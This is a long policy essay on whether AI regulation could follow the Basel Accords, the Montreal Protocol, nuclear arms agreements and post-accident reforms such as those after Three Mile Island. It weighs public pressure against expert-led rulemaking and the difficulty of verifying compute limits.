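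The small number of frontier AI developers makes regulation easier in some ways and harder in others. Regulators can watch a handful of companies more closely than thousands of banks, and only the countries where those companies operate need to agree at first. But it is hard to write a general rule when each decision visibly helps or hurts a particular company, and regulators may depend on those same companies for most of their information. AI regulators also have fewer ordinary failures to learn from, while bank supervisors can study many small bank failures without waiting for a global crisis.

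Governments also have more leverage over banks than over AI developers. A central bank can act as lender of last resort, lending to a bank that is basically sound but cannot raise cash during a panic. Banks need this protection and deposit insurance, and they accept close supervision partly in return. Taxpayers also have an interest in stricter rules because they may have to pay for a rescue. AI developers don't depend on a similar guarantee, and no emergency lender could reverse the worst accidents that safety advocates fear, such as the release of a new pathogen or the loss of control over a model.

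Basel is also slow. Banks had four and a half years to meet the 1988 standard, and Basel II took almost six years to prepare. Ho and colleagues doubt that an international AI body could keep its standards up to date. Mehta wants safeguards to respond within weeks or a few quarters, so governments would have to agree on the formula in advance and let the numbers change without new negotiations. That is possible, but regulators would have to negotiate again if the formula went out of date, as the EU's compute threshold did.

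The hardest problem is rivalry between the United States and China. The countries that founded the Basel Committee were mostly allies, and the two that pushed hardest for the 1988 accord controlled markets the others needed. China joined in 2009, so geopolitical rivals can work together in such a body. But while higher capital requirements reduce bank profits somewhat, a country that limits its most capable AI models may believe it is giving up military power, and would want proof that its rival was doing the same. Banks publish audited accounts, but a secret training run leaves no public record, and invited reviewers could easily miss it.

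American allies and the EU could still use Basel's methods to agree on common reports and tests for models sold in their markets. Government AI testing bodies formed an international network in 2024 without China as a member. A similar group could make rules more consistent among its members, but it would have little power to make Chinese developers follow them. If China joined and the group decided by consensus, as the Basel Committee does, China would have a veto.

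## What experts and public alarm each did for the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent than Basel for a binding limit on AI. Governments signed this treaty in 1987 to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, because CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) report that every UN member had ratified the treaty by 2009, and that by 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the substances it controls.

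Advocates of expert-led AI rules and advocates of mass mobilization could both cite the Montreal Protocol. Diplomats and scientists worked out its terms while most voters paid little attention. But the treaty also followed a consumer revolt in the 1970s and worldwide public alarm in the 1980s.

### Spray cans

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis about how CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone, though nobody had yet observed such a loss. CFCs are so stable that they survive in the lower atmosphere and drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

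Molina and Rowland took the hypothesis directly to the public at a press conference. They warned that losing 10% of the ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott of CFC sprays. The industry bought newspaper advertisements to question the science. In one, DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they harmed health.

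Consumers and companies moved faster than regulators. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its sprays. Other large companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. By the time federal agencies banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978, nearly every American company had switched. The switch was easy because the alternative propellants were cheaper. Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

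Public alarm also gave Congress a reason to legislate. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger public health, without having to prove harm. This wording mattered ten years later, and Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, gives much of the credit for it to Radford Byerly, a House committee staff member few voters had heard of.

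### The slack years

Americans lost interest once CFCs were gone from their spray cans. In 1980 the EPA proposed to control other uses and eventually ban the chemicals. Producers and users formed a lobby to stop it, but Maxwell and Briscoe think public attention had fallen so far that they hardly needed to. The National Academy of Sciences then cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to add new rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Global production began to rise again as manufacturers found new uses for CFCs, according to the White House's *Stratospheric Ozone*.

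During these years, an international group of about 150 scientists spent more than a year on a three-volume assessment of the stratosphere. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research and take "appropriate" measures but set no limit on any chemical.

This period is the best evidence of what the experts could do without public pressure. They built a framework for later agreements and a common body of data. But they did not get any international cuts, partly because the public was indifferent and partly because the science had become less alarming.

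### The ozone hole and the treaty

In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been collapsing every spring, to levels about 40% lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this, and computers processing satellite data had automatically discarded readings that low as errors.

Grundmann writes in *The role of expertise in governance processes* that press coverage rose sharply, and thinks the word "hole" helped. Before the ozone hole was reported, people had worried about the ozone layer thinning gradually over a century. Scientists did not yet know what caused the hole, and the negotiators officially left it out of their talks, so Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger rather than a scientific one.

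In 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups demanded an end to CFCs within ten years, and schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging. EPA officials said only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. That June, DuPont's scientists modeled rising production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The company's environmental manager also believed strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted first. In September, DuPont announced its support for international limits.

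The European Community was still the main opponent. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that his American delegation came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. At home, officials in the Reagan administration tried in 1987 to reverse the US position, arguing among other things that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists, the press and the public ridiculed the officials, and President Reagan personally reaffirmed support for strong controls.

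Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the protocol on September 16, 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. The US Senate approved it unanimously.

Pielke doubts that public opinion had much to do with the Montreal Protocol. In an American poll taken a few months after the signing, ozone depletion ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern. This is good evidence that an issue does not have to be a top priority for voters before governments sign a binding treaty on it. But the joke about sunglasses could backfire only because enough people knew what the ozone layer did. The poll also does not cover the 1970s, when consumers did far more damage to the CFC business than regulators did.

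### Rival explanations

Peter Haas credits an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and want policy to reflect it. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he argues that its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped shape their policies. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the people he had in mind, including Rowland and Molina but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department. If officials who favor a treaty count as members, the network will appear responsible for almost any treaty that passes.

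Benedick himself credits science and diplomacy. He says that most governments and peoples were unaware of the problem or indifferent, and that he never let his delegation exaggerate. He adds that environmental groups generally avoided apocalyptic claims, unlike some later climate campaigners. But in 1986 a leading campaigner warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl look like "a trash fire at the county dump."

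Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) focuses on how each side framed what it knew. India Environment Portal's review, *Science backs the politically correct*, contrasts her approach with the idea that experts simply brought a shared understanding to policymakers. The evidence in 1987 could support more than one policy. If a model might be wrong by a factor of two, for example, the danger could be half or twice as large as predicted. Industry treated this uncertainty as a reason to wait, while advocates saw it as a reason to act early in case the danger was large. Litfin's account helps explain the importance of the 1977 law, which had made precaution the official American approach before the negotiations began.

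Other accounts emphasize DuPont's interests. After the spray market collapsed, American producers had too much capacity and could not raise prices. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not buy them while CFCs were legal, so a treaty would create the market. Customers could also afford the substitutes. If a $500 refrigerator contained a kilogram of CFCs, which cost about $1.50 at the time, a substitute at ten times the price would add only $13.50, or less than 3%.

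Scholars disagree about how ready the substitutes were. Pielke notes that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) replies to this kind of argument that DuPont had abandoned its research by then and resumed it only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. Both can be right, since the company knew of promising chemicals but had no reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on factories until it expected limits on CFCs.

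DuPont's interests therefore explain why it preferred a treaty to strict American rules, but not why it expected those rules. It most likely expected them because of the 1977 law and the public alarm over the ozone hole. Without that alarm, governments might have stopped at the Vienna Convention. The alarm depended on experts, because people can't see the ozone layer.

### How experts tightened the treaty

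Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs entirely. The treaty allowed governments to respond almost as fast.

The Montreal Protocol's most unusual feature is the adjustment, which lets two-thirds of the members vote to speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, as long as they include majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. Six months after formal notice, the new schedule binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no legislature has to ratify it. Members used adjustments to turn the 50% cut by 1999 into a complete phaseout by 1996. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

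The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would lose most of its foreign customers. Poorer countries needed another reason to join. Rich countries used more than 80% of CFCs, and an Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." In 1990 members created a fund that pays the extra cost of switching for developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person.

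Edward Parson gives much of the credit for the rapid phaseout to the treaty's technical panels. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls two American studies from 1979 that estimated how far the country could cut CFC use at any price. The estimates were 25% and 50%. Ten years later, a panel under the protocol found the world could cut the main CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. According to UNEP, the UN's environment program, 110 experts from 22 countries prepared the panel's report.

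The panels succeeded partly because a binding rule already existed. Technology had improved, but experts also had more reason to be candid. In 1979 companies gained nothing by helping regulators. After 1987 the companies that used CFCs faced mandatory cuts and wanted to learn from one another how to make them. The organizers also put people with opposing commercial interests in the same group so that they would challenge each other's claims. Parson says that where companies thought they could still block further controls, they did not take part seriously and the reports were weak.

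Companies had great influence over this quieter stage. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls this technological power, because governments largely learned from companies what was feasible. The chemical industry wanted long-term use of HCFCs, substitutes that still do some harm to ozone. In 1995 the technical panel judged that members could stop using HCFCs by 2015, but at an unjustifiably high cost. Members chose 2020 and allowed another ten years for servicing old equipment. Culpepper would expect this kind of result when few voters are paying attention.

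Public attention could also help or hinder the move away from CFCs. Greenpeace helped persuade German manufacturers to adopt refrigerators that used neither CFCs nor the chemical industry's preferred substitutes. In the United States, the government asked DuPont to make CFCs for an extra year, partly because officials feared that drivers would blame them for more expensive air-conditioning repairs.

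### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs, which replaced many of the earlier chemicals, do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to an amendment to phase them down. Andersen and colleagues trace the amendment to a 2009 paper by a small team of scientists.

Because the amendment covered new chemicals, the United States had to ratify it. The Senate approved it 69 to 27 in September 2022, with little public notice. Congress had already ordered a similar reduction at home in 2020, in a law attached to a large spending bill. American manufacturers supported both measures because they had invested in replacements and did not want to lose export markets.

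The Kigali Amendment shows that a binding treaty can win two-thirds of a divided Senate without a public campaign. But the senators were extending an agreement that had worked for three decades, and the main American producers had asked them to. An AI treaty would have no such history and might pass quietly only if the leading developers wanted it.

### Could AI follow the same pattern?

Governments would need some way to measure the harm from AI. The negotiators of 1987 acted before anyone had detected ozone loss over populated regions, but they had a chemical mechanism that scientists could test and a quantity that instruments could track. Those measurements later justified faster cuts. AI regulators have no comparable quantity. Waiting for a visible warning is also risky. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled before the ozone there suddenly collapsed.

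CFCs were easier to control because few companies made them, and AI also has few producers. But CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, while advanced models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) draws a similar contrast between CFCs and fossil fuels, since many oil and coal companies have little else to sell. Google is more like DuPont because it earns most of its money elsewhere.

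Substitutes are the hardest condition to meet. If a developer found a way to build models that were demonstrably safer and almost as useful, it might lobby for rules that forced its rivals to do the same. The nearest equivalent so far is Anthropic's lobbying for safety standards. But refrigerator makers only wanted something that kept food cold, which other chemicals could do, whereas a government that wants AI for military superiority wants the capability that a pause would forbid.

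Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, add that agreements on new technologies are harder to reach when a few countries have much more at stake than others, or when companies know much more than governments. They think both are true of AI.

The Montreal Protocol could also work despite some cheating, because the damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount of CFCs released. By one industry estimate from the 1990s, up to 20% of the CFCs then in use may have come from the black market. Smuggling delayed the ozone layer's recovery. An AI treaty would need far stricter verification if a single secret training run could produce an uncontrollable system.

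The adjustment procedure may be easier to copy. Governments could ratify a pause treaty once and then lower its computing limit by vote as developers found ways to build more capable systems with less computing. That would partly answer Leicht's objection that rules for AI go out of date. However, the United States and China would probably both insist on a veto because of their military rivalry.

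## Whether nuclear arms agreements needed public pressure

CFCs had no military value, so the ozone treaty is weak evidence about whether rival powers would limit a technology that might decide a war. Nuclear arms agreements are better evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union reached some of them after years of protest, and at least one when hardly any voters were paying attention.

### Fallout

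The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, outer space and underwater. It allows them underground, although most campaigners had wanted all tests to stop.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with almost twice the expected force. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and probably contributed to a crew member's death. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American nuclear weapons, denied that testing harmed health, but its own studies raised concerns about radioactive strontium-90 in food.

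Strontium-90 collects in bones and teeth because the body treats it like calcium. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it, eventually gathering about 300,000. Their first results, published in 1961, showed that levels had risen in children born in the early 1950s. Parents could understand this without following the dispute over safe doses. But the survey can't have started the test ban talks, which opened in Geneva in October 1958.

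Protest helped start nuclear arms agreements. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) reports that President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, and that protest at home and abroad led his administration to take up nuclear testing first. Declassified records fit this account. In 1954 Eisenhower complained to his advisers, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." In January 1959 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission suggested banning only atmospheric tests. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles answered that public relations required the United States to keep asking for a complete ban, even if the chance of Soviet agreement was one in a hundred.

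### Why underground tests continued

Public pressure could keep a complete ban on nuclear tests on the agenda, but it couldn't settle how to verify one. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded such inspectors as spies.

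American officials at first wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose sites at random, a single secret test would have a 20% chance of being inspected, and a series of five tests would have a 68% chance of at least one inspection. The Soviets would accept at most three inspections a year, which would reduce the chance for the series to 14%. President Kennedy eventually considered accepting five inspections, which would raise it only to 23%. By then the two sides were close on the number of inspections but had still not agreed on how they would work.

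Experts in a U.S. Air Force office also made the problem look worse than it was by greatly overestimating the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Soviets rightly challenged the figures. According to Burr and Montford, the work was so highly classified that a review did not find the error for several years. Few voters could have spotted it, but a wider group of outside seismologists might have.

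The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 renewed public fear of nuclear war and made Kennedy and Khrushchev more interested in an agreement. The two leaders and the British prime minister exchanged secret messages, and in June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised. Khrushchev had until then refused a treaty that left out underground tests. Once he accepted such a treaty, inspectors were no longer needed, and negotiators finished after 12 days of talks, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that each side could use its existing systems to monitor the three environments where tests were banned: the atmosphere, outer space and under water.

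Both leaders had strategic reasons as well. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he especially wanted to stop China from getting them. The Soviets worried about West Germany. The American military had great influence over the terms because the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated the treaty in the Senate by opposing it. They supported it after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. By then years of campaigning and a White House publicity drive had made the treaty popular, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

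Fallout then declined toward natural levels, which benefited public health. But underground testing became routine, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop new weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that it did little to limit their arms race, but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries because underground tests cost much more. China and France never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

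Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the movement's decline after 1963 to exhaustion, the Vietnam War and a widespread belief that the danger had passed. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, but the superpowers avoided criticizing each other publicly, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2013). Governments signed a complete test ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it three years later. Monitoring had improved greatly by then, so unreliable detection was no longer the only obstacle.

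### The Freeze

In late 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, began drafting a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been promoting a halt by the United States alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt that bound both countries. PauseAI now similarly asks for a treaty rather than a pause by Western countries alone.

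The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign was far larger than anything AI campaigners have organized. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that nearly a million people attended its rally in New York on June 12, 1982, and that more than 2.3 million Americans signed its petitions. That fall, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983.

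In August 1982, a freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives by two votes. The House passed another in May 1983, by 278 to 149, but the Senate set it aside that October by 58 to 40. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 59% of the vote. If voters resembled the people in the 1983 polls, at least 31% of them supported the freeze but voted for Reagan because they gave other issues more weight.

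The campaign still worried the White House. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group of officials who organized speeches against it. He told Wittner that they saw it as a threat to congressional funding for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. Knopf thinks the movement led Reagan to start arms talks earlier than he had planned, since his administration had wanted to finish a large weapons program first. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

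### Who deserves credit for the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, count 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, only 3% to 4% of the two countries' nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, and both countries could keep the warheads.

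Reagan had offered in November 1981 to cancel planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviets dismantled theirs. Some of his advisers liked this "zero option" because they expected the Soviets to refuse. The History News Network quotes Reagan's recollection that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe," where thousands were protesting. This is strong evidence that protest affected the American offer. But the credit belongs mainly to European protesters, because the American Freeze campaign did not become a mass movement until the following year.

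The protesters then failed to stop the American missiles, which began arriving in Europe in late 1983. Supporters of Reagan's military build-up can argue that this failure made the treaty possible. The new Pershing II missiles could reach Soviet targets in under 15 minutes, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wrote that the treaty "removed a pistol held to our head." If the protesters had stopped the missiles, Gorbachev would have had less reason to give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. The historian Beth Fischer adds that Reagan hated nuclear weapons and saw the build-up as a way to get the Soviets to negotiate. If so, he may have wanted reductions even without the Freeze.

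Other historians give more credit to Gorbachev. He wanted to end an arms race that was damaging the Soviet economy. By early 1987 his experts had told him that Reagan's planned space-based missile defense would not work in the foreseeable future, so he no longer had to insist on limiting it. Reagan needed a success too, after officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

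Wittner replies that the peace movement influenced Gorbachev as well. Gorbachev met its leaders often, and he said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed demands from scientists and antiwar groups. He had an obvious reason to flatter Western activists, but he also followed some of their advice to his own disadvantage, including by unilaterally halting Soviet nuclear tests. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. Gorbachev is a partial exception, though Western activists couldn't threaten him with losing an election and could only persuade him.

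Knopf's conclusion fits this evidence better than Wittner's broader claim that the movement and Gorbachev left Reagan little choice. Knopf finds that protest can put arms control on the agenda and help a president win ratification, but has little effect on the terms. West German public opinion may have affected the terms, however. Late in the talks, the Soviets demanded that West Germany give up 72 older missiles of its own. Chancellor Helmut Kohl reluctantly agreed, partly because most West Germans wanted the treaty.

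Counting missiles also understates the treaty's importance. It removed weapons that left leaders only minutes to decide whether an attack was real, and a much larger reduction in long-range weapons followed in 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violations.

### Export rules behind closed doors

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections of nuclear material and equipment that members exported, but it did not cover technology itself. France, an important exporter, had not signed the treaty.

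The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how advisers offered the US secretary of state two options: a large, well-publicized conference or a "low visibility" meeting of the main nuclear exporters. Kissinger chose the small meeting. France joined after he promised that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, met in London in April 1975 and agreed on guidelines that November. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

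The guidelines are not binding under international law. Each government agreed to export listed goods only under international inspection and to show restraint in selling technology that could produce bomb material. Hardly any voters were watching, but officials considered the issue important because the Indian test had alarmed the exporting governments. The evidence about what led to the agreement is clearer than for the INF Treaty. According to the records, the Group grew out of that alarm and Kissinger's bargaining with France, and a protest movement played no role.

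The sales the Group stopped are harder to identify, because a sale that never happens leaves little trace. One American official wrote that the guidelines closed many loopholes. France later dropped plans to sell plutonium extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but the United States had pressed for this separately.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's failures are easier to find. Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, including any they had built themselves. France refused, so the group's first guidelines did not require it. The guidelines also left out dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, was trying to buy electrical equipment for machines that enrich uranium. The group's members disagreed about its next steps and stopped meeting in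 1978. They resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear program had advanced.

The Group then adopted the stricter inspection rule, but later made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the Group's creation. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists 48 members. Exporters with contracts to protect weakened the early rules, which is consistent with Culpepper's argument. Canada's prime minister complained to Kissinger about "crass business interests." But the companies did not get everything they wanted, because the governments also feared new nuclear powers.

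Members of the Group gave up some sales but did not have to give up their own weapons. American officials expected France to cooperate partly because it wanted to remain the only nuclear power in continental Western Europe. The Group is therefore a better precedent for keeping AI chips from other countries than for a pause that binds the most advanced developers.

### Human cloning

The limits on human cloning, which da Rui and Fournes cite as a moratorium reached without a strong constituency, are weaker than that word suggests. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol binds only the countries that ratified it. Many other countries have their own bans, but the United States has no federal ban on cloning people.

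The public was also paying attention when governments acted. News of Dolly, a cloned sheep, made front pages around the world in 1997, and large majorities in polls opposed cloning people. Cloning therefore had wide public attention for a time without mass mobilization.

Governments readily agreed not to clone babies, because few people wanted to and nobody expected to gain much wealth or power from it. They disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, which many scientists thought valuable. United Nations negotiations on a binding treaty broke down over this disagreement, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. This supports da Rui and Fournes's argument that limits are harder to agree on when a technology is useful.

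### Visible harms and hidden work

Public pressure worked best against dangers people could see or measure. It helped end most atmospheric testing, and it helped produce an offer to remove the missiles Europeans were protesting. It did much less to stop underground tests. The partial test ban was worth having, but it satisfied many people who had wanted more.

A movement against AI could have a similar experience if governments restricted workplace agents but not the models developers use internally, as Leicht fears. Voters would see fewer harmful products and might lose interest. Campaigners who fear loss of control would have to include hidden training in their demands from the start, as PauseAI does, and keep people interested after the first visible success.

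AI agreements would also need a limit that inspectors could check. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals for AI treaties and find that most would regulate models above a certain amount of training computation. Computation depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can detect and count it more easily than they can measure danger. The UK AI Security Institute has said its tests can't certify a system as safe.

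The proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Monitors could probably find a training run at the top of this range more easily, because it needs far more chips. They could easily miss a run near the bottom, as they could a small underground explosion. Better seismometers made a test ban easier to verify, but an AI treaty could become harder to verify over time, because its limits would have to fall as training became more efficient.

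INF inspectors also had a simpler job than AI inspectors would have. They counted missiles, watched both sides destroy them and checked that no banned ones remained. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so inspectors would have to find out what each large cluster was doing as well as where it was. A country might refuse inspections for the same reason as Khrushchev, who did not want outsiders to learn how weak his forces were.

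American officials eventually accepted that test ban inspections needed only to deter cheating, since no system could catch every violation. That made sense because a country usually needed several tests to develop a new weapon, and each test raised the risk of discovery. If inspectors visited a random fifth of suspicious data centers each month, a secret AI training run would have a 20% chance of a visit if it lasted one month and a 67% chance if it lasted five. If a single successful run could be catastrophic, even a 67% chance is too low, and governments would need to monitor the chips continuously.

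## How accidents and crises change quiet regulation

Sudden events prompted some of the quiet agreements described so far. The failure of Bankhaus Herstatt led central bankers to create the Basel Committee, and India's nuclear test led exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Those events mostly alarmed officials, but a salience shock also alarms voters and can turn an obscure area of regulation into a public issue within days.

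### How a shock works

Politicians and reporters usually defer to the experts who run a technical field until an accident suggests that the experts missed something. Everyone else then has a reason to find out what the experts were doing.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in a 1993 book that American policies tend to stay nearly the same for years and then change abruptly. During the stable periods, a small group of officials, companies and specialists controls policy on a subject, and a favorable public image protects them. When that image worsens, critics can take the issue to other congressional committees, the courts or state governments, where the original group has less influence. Nuclear power was one of their main examples. Press coverage had turned negative well before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the industry had already lost much of its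 protection when the accident happened.

John Kingdon's work on policy windows, first published in 1984, explains why preparation matters. He thought governments make major changes when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood coincide. A crisis can supply the problem and the mood overnight, but a good proposal may take years to write. Officials therefore often adopt an existing proposal, even if its author had a different problem in mind.

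Offshore drilling is an example. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling says the American regulator tried from the early 2000s to make every operator adopt a complete safety management system. Britain had required something similar since the early 1990s, in response to a 1988 explosion on a North Sea platform. The American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the industry's technical standards and also lobbied on its behalf, resisted for years. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, and the government announced the requirement that September.

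The opportunity to pass new rules after a crisis ends because public attention fades. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, gradually realizes how much a solution would cost, and then loses interest or turns to something else. But he also noted that agencies and programs created while attention is high often survive after it fades.

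A simple model shows how little extra time a bigger shock may buy. Suppose attention starts at a level A and halves every h months, and politicians act only while it stays above a threshold T. The window then lasts

h × log₂(A / T) months

In a hypothetical example, 40% of voters follow the issue just after an accident, that share halves every four months, and politicians act only while it is at least 10%. That gives them eight months. An accident that alarms twice as many voters gives them only four more. With so little time, reformers who have a finished draft have a large advantage over those who start writing after the accident.

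### The regulator before Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, at a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators misunderstood what was happening and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

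President Carter appointed 12 people to investigate, including a state governor, a union president and a resident of a nearby town. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, found that the plant had kept in most of the radiation. One projection put the expected number of extra cancer deaths among two million people living nearby at 0.7. If λ is the expected number, the chance of exactly k deaths is

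e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

An expected 0.7 deaths from cancer caused by the accident means about a 50% chance of no deaths, 35% of one and 12% of two. About 325,000 of the same people would eventually die of cancer from other causes. The main effect on health was severe but short-lived stress, which officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made worse by warning of a hydrogen explosion that could not have happened. About 144,000 people left the area.

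The physical harm was therefore small compared with the alarm, but the alarm led outsiders to examine a regulator that few people had been watching. Congress had split the NRC from the old Atomic Energy Commission so that one agency would no longer both promote and regulate nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission found that some of the promotional attitude had survived, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC relied heavily on companies' own records and made little use of its power to fine them. If a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license a new plant without solving it.

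Other failures were honest mistakes. Engineers and regulators had worried most about a break in one of the huge pipes that carry cooling water. They paid less attention to small leaks, which are more common and require operators to respond correctly. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned in a memo that operators might wrongly turn off the emergency cooling, as some had in an earlier incident, but nobody sent the operators new instructions. Better protection against lobbying would have reduced regulatory capture, but it would not have made anyone act on the memo.

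### New rules and an unexpected veto

The Kemeny Commission doubted that stricter rules alone would help, because the rules were already so long and complicated that companies confused following them with being safe. It wanted a single administrator from outside the agency to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter strengthened the chairman's powers but kept the five commissioners.

Several of the changes that followed the Three Mile Island accident addressed what had gone wrong. NRC's *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Three Mile Island* describes stricter training and licensing for operators, at least two resident inspectors at every site, and a new office to review reports from operating plants. The NRC created that office because similar malfunctions had occurred elsewhere and nobody had put the information together.

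The new emergency rule had the less predictable effect of making state governments a new place to fight nuclear power, though Baumgartner and Jones would expect this. The rule required owners to work with state and local authorities on plans to evacuate people within ten miles of a plant. New York refused to help plan for Shoreham, a new plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed not to operate it. Massachusetts tried to block the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire, in the same way. In 1988 the NRC decided it could evaluate a company's own plan if a state refused to cooperate, and Seabrook opened.

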